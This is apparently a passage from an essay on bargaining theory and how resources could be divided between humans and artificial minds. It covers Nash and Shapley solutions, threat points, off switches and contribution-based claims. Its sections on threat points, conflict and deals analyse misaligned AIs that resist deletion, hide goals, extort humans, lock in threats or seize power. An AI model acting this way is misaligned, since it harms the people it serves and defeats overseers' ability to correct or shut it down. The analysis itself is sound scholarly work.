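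We can also compare how much risk of a breakdown each side would accept. Suppose humans demand 50 units, while the artificial minds offer them 33.3 and want to keep 66.7. Humans would hold out for 50 only if the chance of ending up with nothing were below 18 percent. The artificial minds would hold out for 66.7 at any risk below 25 percent. Because they would accept a greater risk, they can push harder for a larger share.

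This is an instance of a theorem that Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler published in 1981. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) states that if one bargainer is more averse to risk than another over all possible outcomes, the less risk-averse one does better against any opponent. The theorem holds for both solutions, which is why humans get less than half under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule as well.

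However, Rausser and Simon also show that the result is fragile. Under Nash's rule, the outcome depends on a bargainer's attitude to gambles that could end badly, especially in breakdown, and not on aversion to gambles between good outcomes. Rausser and Simon prove that for any bargainer there is another who is more cautious about everything except the very worst outcomes, yet gets more against every opponent.

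A version of the 100-unit example shows how a survival threshold could help humans. Suppose that humans need 20 units to survive, so that any amount up to 20 is as bad for them as no agreement, and that they value a larger total of x units at √(x − 20). Above 20 units, their returns diminish even faster than in the original example. But Nash's rule gives them 46.7 units instead of 33.3, because an offer that lets them barely survive is hardly better than no agreement, so they have little reason to accept it. The common claim that diminishing returns will make humans weak bargainers therefore depends on how they value small amounts, while most discussion of human satiation is about large amounts.

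There are other reasons to doubt that the theorem settles the matter:

- Nobody faces any risk in the final division of the 100 units, so Volij and Winter find it puzzling that attitudes to risk should affect it. They reworked the problem using Yaari's theory of choice, in which each extra dollar is worth the same and caution shows up in how people treat probabilities. Between two risk-averse bargainers, a change in how cautious one of them is then has no effect on the division, and each would get half.
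- The agreement itself might be risky, as a joint plan to settle distant stars surely would be. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found that risk aversion is not always a disadvantage in such cases. One way to see why is that a cautious party needs better terms before it will sign up to a gamble.
- Models that follow the negotiation move by move disagree with one another. In Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, each side chooses how tough to be, toughness raises the risk of breakdown, and the more risk-averse player gets the smaller share. In *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game*, where the players take turns making offers, risk aversion may raise a player's payoff.

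### Rescaling the utilities and adding them

Another approach is to scale each side's utility to 0 at the threat point and 1 at the most it could hope for, then choose the agreement with the highest total. Kalai-Smorodinsky also uses each side's maximum as the yardstick, but the two methods can give very different results.

| If human returns are | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Highest rescaled total |
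|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 33.3 | 38.2 | 25 |
| Linear up to 90 units, then zero | 50 | 47.4 | 90 |
| Linear throughout | 50 | 50 | Any split |

(The artificial minds' returns are linear in every row, and the entries are units to humans.)

On the square-root curve, this rule is the worst of the three for humans. But if humans have no use for more than 90 units, each unit up to that limit brings them one ninetieth of the way to their maximum, while each unit brings the artificial minds only one hundredth of the way to theirs. Humans therefore get all 90. The side whose returns run out sooner gets nearly everything, which reverses the usual result about diminishing returns.

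The rule is also unstable. If both sides have linear returns and the threat point gives one side slightly more than the other, the rule gives that side everything. This happens because that side has slightly less left to gain, so each unit it receives counts for slightly more. The other side can end up worse off than with no agreement. If the other side started with slightly more instead, it would get everything. This is a bad way to divide the world's resources, and it shows that the way utilities are scaled can determine who gets what.

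### What the calculation takes for granted

Nash assumed that the bargainers are highly rational, know each other's preferences fully, and are "equal in bargaining skill". Each assumption is harder to accept when humans bargain with artificial minds than when a buyer bargains with a seller.

Each bargainer's preferences must be known and fixed. Humans who could convince the artificial minds that human returns were linear would get 50 units instead of 33.3. A worse problem is that someone can choose or change an artificial mind's preferences. If the minds also valued units by their square root, both sides would get 50. Rewriting the minds to have linear returns would gain them 16.7 units without making them any more useful or deserving. The human curve is also partly a choice. If the human side counts people who might one day exist, its share moves towards half.

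The calculation also requires each side to act as a single bargainer. Nash himself treated nations and labour unions this way, but the simplification affects the result. In the case of the two rival factions, the artificial minds cut the human share under Nash's rule from 33.3 units to 20 by splitting into two parties. Humans could return to 33.3 by splitting into two blocs of their own. Because the rule rewards each side for dividing into more parties, it needs some outside limit on who counts as a party.

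Symmetry means that the rule may use only the possible agreements and the threat point. Who built the solar collectors, who needs food and who was here first affect the result only if they change one of these. Symmetry doesn't mean that humans and artificial minds are morally equal or that their populations are the same size.

Symmetry means assuming that both sides negotiate equally well. That is hard to believe as a forecast of real talks between people and minds that think thousands of times faster, but it is much more attractive as a standard of fairness, because a fair arbitrator would ignore which side had the better negotiators.

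### Unequal weights

Vartiainen shows that if we drop symmetry and keep Nash's other conditions, we get a family of weighted solutions. In these, we raise each side's gain to the power of its weight before multiplying the two gains together. In the 100-unit example, humans get 100a/(a + 2b) units if their weight is a and the artificial side's weight is b.

| Human weight : artificial weight | Units to humans | Units to humans if both have linear returns |
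|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 81.8 | 90 |
| 2 : 1 | 50 | 66.7 |
| 1 : 1 | 33.3 | 50 |
| 1 : 5 | 9.1 | 16.7 |
| 1 : 99 | 0.5 | 1 |

Humans need twice the weight of the artificial minds to get half the units. The table also shows that we can get any split by choosing suitable weights. Without symmetry, the theory no longer determines how the units should be divided, so whoever chooses the weights needs to justify them on other grounds.

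Patience is the best-studied source of bargaining weight. In the alternating-offers game, the two sides take turns proposing a split, and every refusal causes a delay. Vartiainen shows that when both sides are equally patient, the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the delays get shorter. When one side is more patient, the outcome approaches a weighted solution that gives that side more weight. If humans discount the future at 5 percent a year and artificial minds at 1 percent, the weights are 1 to 5 and humans get 9.1 units.

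This is a plausible forecast, since a mind that doesn't age and costs little to run loses little by waiting, but it is a poor justification. Humans would be impatient largely because they have to eat and will die, and it is hard to see why that should reduce what they are owed.

Population size might be a better reason to give the two sides different weights. If every human and every artificial mind bargains separately, and each cares only about its own resources, the result is the same as weighting each side by its population. Eight billion humans facing 792 billion artificial minds would get 0.5 percent of the resources. Each human would get half as much as each mind, because each extra unit benefits a human less than the one before. This argument depends on the population count, which minds that can copy themselves can change.

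Doubt about moral status could also justify unequal weights. Someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that artificial minds have any claim might give them a weight of 0.3 against 1 for humans, which leaves humans with 62.5 units and the artificial minds with 37.5. If the minds do have claims, this gives them too little because of someone else's uncertainty, and if they don't, it gives them 37.5 units that nobody owed them. The split may still be a sensible hedge, but it isn't a fair bargain between two parties who recognise each other.

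Power is probably the worst reason to give one party a larger weight. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extends his bargaining theory to situations in which the parties can threaten each other. In that version, a stronger party's threats already improve its position, so giving it a larger weight because it is strong would count its strength twice.

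## Threat points: how power enters the division

The bargains in the last section left both sides with nothing if talks failed. Real parties would each keep whatever they could produce, hold or seize without an agreement, and Nash's rule divides only the surplus beyond that.

Suppose a conflict would destroy 39 of the 100 units and leave humans with 1 and artificial minds with 60. Human utility at the threat point is √1 = 1, so under Nash's rule the humans' share x maximises (√x − 1) × (40 − x). Humans therefore get 16 units and the minds get 84.

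If a breakdown would leave humans with nothing and the minds with d units, the product is √x × (100 − d − x), which peaks at x = (100 − d)/3. Humans get a third of what the minds couldn't get alone. As d approaches 100, the human share approaches zero, although neither side's needs or merits have changed. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives humans 38.2 percent of the same remainder, so their share also approaches zero under that rule.

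| Humans, if talks fail | Artificial minds, if talks fail | Humans, under Nash's rule | Artificial minds, under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 25 | 0 | 58.9 | 41.1 |
| 0 | 60 | 13.3 | 86.7 |
| 1 | 60 | 16 | 84 |
| 1 | 95 | 2.8 | 97.2 |
| 0 | 99 | 0.3 | 99.7 |

### Lost productivity and human control

Artificial minds that depend on human technicians, miners and builders can't do much without an agreement, so their threat point d is close to zero. Each task that machines take over raises d. By the end of automation in Restrepo's model, a strike by human workers would barely reduce output, so threatening one would gain them almost nothing.

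In the economy from the section on human income, output is $600 million and human wages are $6 million. If the minds own all the hardware, they can make $594 million alone. Suppose humans can fall back on the $4 million they made before automation. Working together then adds only $2 million, and under Nash's rule humans get about $5 million. That is less than the $6 million they would earn in a competitive labour market, because minds that bargain as one party don't bid against each other for workers.

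Human control can keep d low even after human work has lost its value. A mind needs chips and electricity. While humans own both, and courts and police enforce their ownership, humans can switch off a mind that refuses a deal. Salib and Goldstein point out that even an off switch that works only some of the time makes conflict worse for the AIs. They also sketch a "dead hand", a system that would cripple production of the most advanced AI chips in an emergency. Humans would lose much less than the AIs, since most ordinary computing runs on other hardware.

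Suppose humans would get nothing from a conflict with or without a dead hand, but the dead hand would cut the minds' payoff from 60 units to 30. The human share of the agreement would then rise from 13.3 units to 23.3 solely because conflict had become worse for the minds.

This kind of power lasts only as long as humans run the police, the armies and the chip factories, and machines that can replace workers may be able to replace soldiers too. Humans who foresee this have a reason to act early, because if the minds' threat point rises from 0 to 95, they can expect their own share to fall from a third to a few percent. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens.

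### Salib and Goldstein's conflict game

A threat point is the outcome if talks fail, but the two sides might never start talking. Salib and Goldstein model that possibility as a game between humans and capable AIs that plan ahead and are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals humans don't want them to pursue. The model depends only on how AIs behave, so it applies whether or not they have moral status.

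Each side either attacks the other or ignores it. For humans, attacking includes shutting an AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, as well as war. Each cell lists the AIs' payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the AIs ignore humans, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for humans either way, and the same is true for the AIs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 2,000 in total, when they could have had 6,000 by ignoring each other.

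Only the order of the numbers matters, and Salib and Goldstein trace it to current law. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent, so the owner wants to replace it. An AI that expects this has a reason to resist. The owner gets the benefit of the shutdown, while everybody shares the risk that the AI retaliates. Threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't deter it, because it already expects to be deleted.

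In the model, a legal right not to be deleted makes human exploitation of AIs milder but does not end it. AIs that obey get 1,500 instead of 0, and humans get 3,500 instead of 5,000. AIs now prefer obeying to fighting, since a war would bring them only 1,000, and humans still prefer exploiting them to leaving them alone.

But this works only if there is enough to share. If attacking a passive opponent brought in 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer could give the AIs more than 1,000 and still leave humans more than 3,000. The promise is also hard to believe. Everything it gives the AIs comes from humans, so the AIs would expect humans to take it back.

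### How trade changes the game

This is why Salib and Goldstein favor contract and property rights instead. A court can enforce the sale of a vaccine formula for computing time, but it could not enforce a promise by the two sides not to overthrow each other, because a breach might leave nobody able to sue.

In the model, each trade of this kind is worth 3 to each side, and trading can continue only as long as nobody attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could get from a successful surprise attack.

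They leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and argue that including it would generally just require more trades. This is too optimistic. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less to a party than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, which is less than the gain from attacking. For trade to be worth more, the discount has to stay below 0.06 percent per trade. That is easy if the parties trade many times a day, but hard for a party that expects the other to have nothing left to sell next year.

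Mutual attack also remains possible, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting rights early would help by showing the AIs that humans intend to trade.

Even if trade keeps the peace, it doesn't determine how much each side gets. In another of their examples, a war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer a deal that gives each of them 40 percent plus part of what the war would have destroyed. In the 100-unit example, an even chance of winning the remaining 80 units is worth only as much to humans as 20 units for certain. Any deal that gives humans between 20 and 60 units is better than war for both sides. Nash's rule gives them 38.5, but 21 would also keep the peace.

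### Would the AIs end up owning everything?

AIs that can own property might end up with nearly all of it, for the reasons given earlier. Each purchase would also raise their threat point, because they would keep whatever they own if talks fail.

Salib and Goldstein reply that AIs could have reason to trade with humans long after they surpass us at everything. They imagine a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She saves money by paying a slower accountant $300 instead of giving up $500 of legal work. Similarly, an AI that wants to find prime numbers and is short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, so that all its chips can search for primes. People could become very rich this way, even with a small share of the total.

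The argument depends on what the AI is short of. Humans don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize all power production and "let humans starve in the dark". They also accept that their case for AI rights as a way of keeping humans safe fails once human work is worthless and the AIs have bought whatever resources they want.

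They propose legal duties to delay this. The law could forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, buying weapons or investing in political influence. Penalties would work because AIs with property would have something to lose.

These duties might help for a while. But if companies can manufacture new AI workers and chips whenever they need them, the shortage that makes human work worth buying may not last. Property rights protect humans best while humans still have something to sell, when their threat point is fairly strong anyway.

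### Deals with partly misaligned AIs

*Agenda*, a 2026 research proposal, discusses infrastructure for trading with AIs whose goals only partly conflict with ours. At present, an AI that reveals such goals can expect retraining or shutdown, so its best option is to hide them. In one example, an AI estimates that it has a 20 percent chance of taking over the world. It could offer not to try if its developers agree not to delete it, and propose an 80–20 split. If the developers then reveal defences that cut its chance to 5 percent, its share shrinks. In another example, an AI with a 99.9 percent chance offers humans 0.1 percent of the reachable universe. Accepting would be better for humans than a fight they would almost certainly lose, but having to accept would mean they had already failed badly at making AI safe.

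The proposal's splits match the odds. Nash's rule gives different numbers if we assume the winner would take all 100 units and a fight would destroy nothing.

| AI's chance of winning | Human share if shares match the odds | Human share under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 92.6 |
| 20% | 80 | 71.9 |
| 50% | 50 | 36.9 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.035 |

In every row, humans get a smaller share than their odds of winning a fight, because they would rather have a certain amount than gamble for more. The shares change again if a fight might also destroy the world. The two sides may also want different things, in which case a good deal wouldn't divide the universe like a plot of land.

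Whatever the formula, a side's odds of winning a fight are a poor guide to what it deserves. A burglar with a 20 percent chance of getting away with the silver isn't entitled to a fifth of it. *Agenda* separates two reasons for sharing with an AI. If we care about its well-being, the terms should reflect what we think is right, and we would share even if we were in full control. If we share for strategic reasons, the terms reflect what each side could do alone. Better security reduces how much a strategic deal has to give the AI, so AI companies have a selfish reason to invest in it.

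Such deals also need conditions that may not hold. According to LessWrong's short guide *Dealmaking*, they typically assume that the AI can't take over, that it believes the humans' promises, that humans could detect cheating, and that the AI's goals take few resources to satisfy. Minds with linear returns, like those in the 100-unit example, always want more, so deals with them require the most resources.

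Trust may be the hardest condition to meet, because researchers often deceive AIs in safety tests. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to pass its objections on to Fish. Rewards can also backfire, because an AI that can sell evidence of its past scheming for $5,000 apiece has a reason to scheme and keep the evidence.

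### Trade and extortion

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a trade in which an AI helps make future AIs safe and, in return, the developers donate to a foundation that furthers the AI's interests. Both sides do better than if they had nothing to do with each other. By contrast, "Pay me or I'll sabotage your power grid" is extortion, because the victim would be better off if the other party didn't exist.

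Bargaining theory treats a threat to attack the same way as a threat to walk away. In his 1953 paper, Nash lets each side choose what it will do if talks fail. These choices set the threat point, which is what each side would get without a deal, and the usual rule then divides the surplus. Suppose that without a deal the two sides would go their separate ways, leaving humans with 10 units and the minds with 60. Nash's rule would then give humans 23.6. If the minds threaten to attack instead, failed talks would leave humans with 1 unit and the minds with 50, because fighting uses up resources. The human share falls to 19.6. The minds gain 4 units by threatening an attack that would leave them with 10 fewer units than walking away.

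Humans can also make threats. If they respond with a dead hand (a system that retaliates automatically) that would cut the minds' 50 units to 30, the human share rises to 26.8. In this version of the theory, each side gains by preparing harm it hopes never to do, and the preparations use up some of the 100 units.

A threat works only if the other side believes it, and Nash assumed that the parties had to carry out their threats. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) gives the theory a firmer basis by developing Nash's suggestion about which of the game's possible outcomes to expect. It then applies similar reasoning to bargainers who deal with each other repeatedly, where enforcing threats is much less of a problem.

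Artificial minds may be much better than people at making threats believable. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, June 2026) models two AIs that can bind themselves in ways people can't. Before talks begin, each can commit itself to a program that decides what it will demand and what it will do if the demands clash. For example, a program might demand everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight if they disagree. An AI can also refuse to learn what the other has committed to, so that the other gains nothing by committing first.

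DiGiovanni allows the two programs to make incompatible demands. If one AI has locked in a demand for 50 percent and the other a demand for 70 percent, talks fail and each does what it said it would do in that case. The Nash solution rules this out by assumption.

DiGiovanni's model includes only AIs. The danger for humans is that only the artificial minds could make such commitments. Suppose again that a conflict would leave humans with 1 unit and the minds with 60. If the minds bind themselves to accept no less than 98 units, humans should take the remaining 2 rather than end up with 1, although Nash's rule would have given them 16.

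### Gauthier's proviso

Gauthier tried to keep extortion out of the bargain. His proviso in *Morals by Agreement*, adapted from John Locke's theory of property, forbids people to improve their own position by making others worse off than they would have been without the interaction. Anything someone gained by breaking the proviso doesn't count towards their starting point. A slave owner can't use slavery as the starting point and offer his slaves slightly better treatment, because the relevant comparison is with how they would live if he weren't there.

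In the two-threat example, the proviso rules out both the attack and the dead hand. Humans start from 10 units and the minds from 60, and humans get 23.6 units.

The proviso removes bargaining advantages that come from harming people, but it does nothing about unequal productivity. Minds that could make 99 units alone haven't made anybody worse off by being able to do so. They therefore keep the advantage of not needing humans, and humans who could make nothing alone still get a third of a unit.

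"Without the interaction" is also hard to define here. If humans vanished today, capable minds might carry on, whereas if humans had never existed, there would be no such minds and d would be zero. The second comparison favors humans, but the same reasoning would let parents claim a share of everything their children ever earn. Deletion raises a similar problem. An AI that asks for resources in return for not resisting shutdown looks like an extortionist if it is the company's property, but if it is a mind with moral status, the company made the first threat by proposing to delete it.

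### Is threat advantage a basis for justice?

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, rejected bargaining power as a basis for justice. One of his targets was a 1950s lecture by the philosopher Richard Braithwaite about two neighbours, Luke the pianist and Matthew the trumpeter, who can hear each other through the wall and have to divide the evenings between them. Matthew prefers both of them playing at once to silence, while Luke prefers silence. Matthew therefore has less to lose if they fail to agree, and Braithwaite's solution gave him about three evenings in five. Rawls objected that a taste for noise gives nobody a claim to more evenings.

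Rawls later wrote that a fair agreement between free and equal persons must remove the bargaining advantages that build up over a society's history (quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). He listed threat advantage, political power, wealth and native endowments as things that are "not the basis of political justice". By that standard, neither the 60 units the minds would get in a conflict nor their greater ability should affect the split.

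Brian Barry, a British political theorist, called the opposing view "justice as mutual advantage" in *Theories of Justice* (1989). On this view, the rules of justice are the terms on which self-interested people would do better together than apart. Barry objected that such rules give the least to the people who most need protection, and nothing to those with nothing to offer. Rawls compared such agreements to a treaty between rival states, which lasts only while the balance of power holds. If d rises every year, the minds have a reason to renegotiate every year.

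Contractarians, who base morality on agreement between self-interested parties, have a serious reply. They argue that rules must give the strong a reason to keep them. If conflict would bring the minds 60 units, they would do worse by accepting an equal split of 50, and if they refuse it, humans end up with 1 unit instead of 16. Wage negotiations and peace treaties already reflect bargaining power, and few people call every wage agreement unjust for that reason.

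This is good advice about what humans could hope to get, but it doesn't show that the minds would owe them no more. A family may be wise to pay a ransom without thinking the kidnapper has earned it. The reply is also weaker if the strong party can act from a sense of fairness as well as from self-interest. Some people do, and whether artificial minds do may depend on how humans build and train them. If they don't, humans would do better to settle the terms before anyone knows who will be stronger.

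### People who can't bargain

People with the most severe cognitive disabilities may never work, make an agreement or threaten anyone, and all humans might one day be in the same position. Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people born with severe impairments fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum treated this exclusion as a reason to reject the whole approach.

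In 1751, David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind to resist us or make us feel their anger. He wrote that we would be bound by kindness to treat them gently, but would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. Humans would be in the same position as these creatures in a world of much more capable artificial minds.

Contractarians have offered several ways to bring disabled people back in, and they don't work equally well for humans facing artificial minds:

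- Anyone can become disabled, so self-interested people would agree to insure each other. This doesn't help people who are disabled from birth, and no artificial mind risks waking up as a human. But a mind does risk becoming obsolete, and might want a general rule that protects whoever can no longer compete.
- Healthy people care about disabled relatives and bargain on their behalf. Some minds might care about humans in this way, particularly if we design them to. Human welfare would then depend on how many such minds there were and how much power they had.
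- Self-interested people can keep up a custom of supporting those who contribute nothing, as long as anyone who stops paying loses the cooperation of everyone else. Peter Vanderschraaf set out a game of this kind in *Justice as Mutual Advantage and the Vulnerable* (2011). Minds that depend on each other could support humans in the same way. But a custom of leaving humans out would be just as stable, and nothing in the game favours the kinder one.

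Many societies support people who will never be able to repay them or strike back, so threat advantage can't be the only thing that shapes real institutions. But those who pay for this support are mostly relatives and fellow citizens, who can easily imagine needing it themselves. The treatment of farm animals, which also can't bargain, is a more worrying precedent.

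## Shares according to contribution

Threats are a poor basis for a fair division because dividing by them rewards the power to do harm. Contribution looks like a better basis, since most people think that whoever did more of the work has earned more of the product. But humans and artificial minds would often produce things together, so dividing by contribution requires measuring how much of the joint product came from each side. Economists have two main ways to do this, the marginal product and the Shapley value.

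### Marginal product as a just wage

The American economist John Bates Clark, in *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), argued that free competition tends to give each worker and each owner of capital what they create. In his account, each worker's wage equals what the last worker hired adds to output. Suppose one worker in a workshop makes 50 chairs a month, two make 90 and three make 120. The third worker adds 30 chairs, so the owner won't pay that worker more than the value of 30 chairs, and if the wage were lower, a rival workshop would offer more. The three workers are interchangeable, so they all earn the same wage. Wages total 90 chairs, and the remaining 30 go to the owner as the product of the workshop and tools.

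Clark thought the case for the economic system depended on this result. In the opening chapter of *The Distribution of Wealth*, he wrote that if employers were robbing workers of what they made, every right-minded man should become a socialist. He declined to say whether paying people what they produce is "in the highest sense, just", leaving that question to ethics. But he called a system that pays them less an "institutional robbery", and most readers took him to be defending the wages of his day.

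Fiorito and Vatiero's *On John Bates Clark's "Naive Productivity Ethics." A Note* shows that economists of almost every school objected to Clark. Thomas Nixon Carver, who had studied under him, pointed out that the income from land and machines goes to their owners. He argued that capital would not exist without people who save, but land would still exist without landlords. Someone could therefore accept all of Clark's economics and still want the state to collect the rent from land.

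Carver's objection matters more when the machine might be a mind. Clark himself wrote that "only a sentient being has claims". If a program has no moral status, it is capital, and its product belongs to its owner. If the program is an artificial mind, the same output, produced in the same way, becomes its wages, and the owner can claim only rent for the hardware.

Walter Adriance of Princeton argued in 1914 that labour and capital have no separate products when they cooperate. The result is their joint product, he wrote, and crediting it to either one alone is a "verbal absurdity". For example, suppose humans alone could make 10 units, artificial minds alone could make 80, and both together make 100. Output would fall by 20 without the humans and by 90 without the minds. Giving each group the amount that would be lost without it would take 110 units, but there are only 100 to share.

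Full automation weakens this objection. In Restrepo's model, the contributions of people and machines add up, so it makes sense to say that a worker produced $60,000 and the machines produced the rest. Clark's accounting therefore works best in a fully automated economy, where humans receive 1 percent of the income or less under it.

Other critics asked why a high marginal product should earn a high income. Herbert Davenport noted that employers will pay people to adulterate food or write false advertisements if the work brings in money. Frank Knight added that scarcity can make a trivial service valuable, and that inherited ability may have no better moral standing than inherited property. Clark's son, also an economist, later retreated to a narrower principle: if two people have equal abilities and one does twice as much useful work, that person has a claim to twice the reward. This is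 much easier to accept, but it gives no rule for dividing resources between humans and artificial minds, whose abilities would differ mainly because engineers designed the artificial ones.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed another measure in 1951. If the parties arrive one at a time, each can be credited with the output its arrival adds. A party's Shapley value is the average of this credit over all the orders in which the parties could arrive.

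| Order of arrival | Humans add | Artificial minds add |
|---|---|---|
| Humans first | 10 | 90 |
| Artificial minds first | 20 | 80 |
| Average | 15 | 85 |

The two averages add up to exactly 100. Shapley proved that no other formula meets these four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total output.
- Symmetry: two parties that add the same amount to every possible group get the same share.
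- Null player: a party that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the parties work on two separate projects, each party's share of the combined output is the sum of its shares in the two projects.

Additivity looks more like a bookkeeping convenience than a principle of justice, but the formula can be derived without it, from efficiency, symmetry and the requirement that a party's share depend only on what it adds to each group.

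With two parties, each one gets what it could make alone plus half of the extra output from working together. Humans get 10 units plus half of the extra 10, for a total of 15. Nash's bargaining rule gives them almost the same amount, 14.8 units, if the threat points are what each party could make alone and humans value units at the square root of their number. But the contribution rule counts only production, so an army or an off switch doesn't increase its owner's share.

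The results change sharply with the assumptions about who could produce what:

| Situation | Humans alone | Artificial minds alone | Together | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human work still adds something | 10 | 80 | 100 | 15 |
| Humans add nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| The minds could not exist without human makers | 10 | 0 | 100 | 55 |
| As above, but human work is now worthless | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

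The null-player condition requires the zero in the second row. Anyone who wants humans to get something in that case has to reject the condition or deny that humans add nothing.

The third row contradicts this. It has the same people, machines and output as the first row, but it assumes that humans never built the minds, rather than that they stop cooperating today. If past contributions count, human makers can therefore keep half of the output even after their own work has lost all its value.

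### What humans put into artificial minds

Humans supplied the research, money and hardware used to build AI systems, and the writing the systems learn from. One objection to counting these inputs is that society has already paid for them. Engineers drew salaries and investors received equity, so giving them a further share of resources would pay them twice.

This is a fair reply to an engineer, but a weaker one to the people whose words or work became training data, many of whom received nothing for it. In a Yale Law Journal essay, Ajunwa calls the data that employers coercively collect from workers and use to automate their jobs "captured capital", and she describes three possible legal remedies.

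Marginal product is a bad way to value the writing used to train a model. If a company deleted one novelist's books from the training set, the model would hardly change, so her marginal product is close to zero. The same is true of every other writer, yet without any human writing there would be no model. The Shapley value avoids this problem because it averages her marginal product over every order in which the writers' work could be added, including those in which her books come early and the model has little else to learn from.

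Neither measure determines who should get credit for the contributions of the dead, such as writing and arithmetic. We could treat human culture as a common inheritance and credit everyone now living, which would support a claim by humanity as a whole and not only by AI companies. But an artificial mind trained on human books could argue that it is an heir too.

Suppose an AI spends 100 subjective years, which fast hardware might fit into a few months, finding a cure for cancer. No human helps with the research, but the AI learned from human text through algorithms that humans devised, though it may also have helped with its own training and generated much of the training data.

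Suppose the cure is worth 100 units and needed every contributor. The Shapley value then gives them equal shares, so the result depends on how we list them. If the list is "humans" and "the AI", each gets 50. If we list writers, researchers, investors and chip makers separately, humans together get 80 and the AI gets 20. If we list humans once, but also list three earlier AIs that helped to train this one, humans get 20. The four conditions don't determine which list is right.

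The size of a contribution also depends on what would have happened without it. If human scientists would have found the same cure ten years later, the AI contributed ten years of earlier treatment, but only a week if another company's AI would have found it the next week. The same applies to the AI's human makers, since a rival laboratory might have built a similar AI.

Some people would rather reward sacrifice than results. A person who spent 100 years on a cure would have given up a whole life. A mind that could run for thousands of years and enjoys research might sacrifice little by doing the same work, while one that hated every hour would sacrifice an enormous amount. Rewarding an AI's sacrifice would therefore require knowing what those years were like for it.

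### Does making someone give a lasting claim on their output?

The calculation that gave human makers 55 units would also give parents a large part of whatever their child earns. If two parents and a child are all necessary, each gets a third. But the four grandparents were necessary as well, which cuts the child's share to a seventh. Over ten generations there are 2,046 ancestors, if nobody appears twice in the family tree, and the child's share falls to about a twentieth of 1 percent.

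Almost nobody believes that parents are entitled to a share of everything their children make, so being necessary for someone's existence is not enough to give a person that claim. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin made a similar point in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), arguing that theories on which people own what they produce would, taken literally, make mothers the owners of their children.

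Defenders of the makers' claim can point out that an AI company isn't much like a parent. It spends billions of dollars expecting a return, and might never have built the mind otherwise. It also designs the mind's abilities and, to some extent, what the mind wants. The spending is a good reason for some repayment, but the control over what the mind wants is not, and may even count against the company. If parents could design a child who longed to hand over her wages, few people would think this strengthened their right to the money.

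People accept smaller claims of this kind. Adults often support elderly parents, and state pensions use part of each working generation's income to support the generation that raised it. Inventors hold patents for about 20 years. If a makers' claim expired like a patent, the human share would start near 55 units and later drop to 15. But all 55 units might belong to one company's shareholders, so the claim would do little for most humans unless the units were also shared among them.

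### Copying and the pay of artificial minds

Artificial minds might earn very little even if their makers had no claim on their earnings, because someone could keep making more of them. In the workshop, each new worker lowered the wage of every other worker, and the number of artificial minds can grow much faster than the number of carpenters.

Suppose a laboratory can use many copies of the same mind. The first copy adds $100 an hour to the laboratory's output, and each further copy adds $1 less than the one before. Each copy costs $2 an hour to run, so it pays to add copies up to the ninety-ninth, which adds exactly $2. The copies are interchangeable, so each earns $2 an hour. Together they produce $5,049 an hour with the laboratory and get $198, which they spend on electricity and computing. The other $4,851 goes to whoever owns the laboratory. A human who can do only what one copy does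 also earns $2 an hour.

An essay in *Economic Essays in Honor of John Bates Clark* explains that the classical school after David Ricardo expected wages above subsistence to lead to more births, and the extra workers to push wages back down. This prediction failed in rich countries, partly because people chose to have fewer children. Companies that profit from each extra copy of an artificial mind have no similar reason to stop making more.

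If the minds controlled the copying and stopped at 50, each would earn $51 an hour. Total output would fall to $3,775, but the minds' income would rise from $198 to $2,550. Their skill and effort would be the same, so most of the gain would be a reward for scarcity.

The Shapley value doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a job needs one machine and one mind, and 99 identical copies of a mind could run on the only machine. The machine's owner adds the whole value of the job unless the owner arrives first, so the owner gets 99 percent and the copies share the other 1 percent. Paying for contribution may therefore give most of the output to the owners of chips, energy, land or patents, whether those owners are human or artificial.

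### Is ownership a contribution?

Suppose a factory owner has 50 workers, and each adds $10 an hour with the factory and nothing without it. The owner's Shapley value is $250 an hour, half the output, and each worker's is $5. This counts letting people into the factory as a contribution. If instead the factory is open to everyone, the owner adds nothing and each worker gets the full $10. The formula doesn't settle which assumption is right, so we have to decide whose factory it is before we can apply it.

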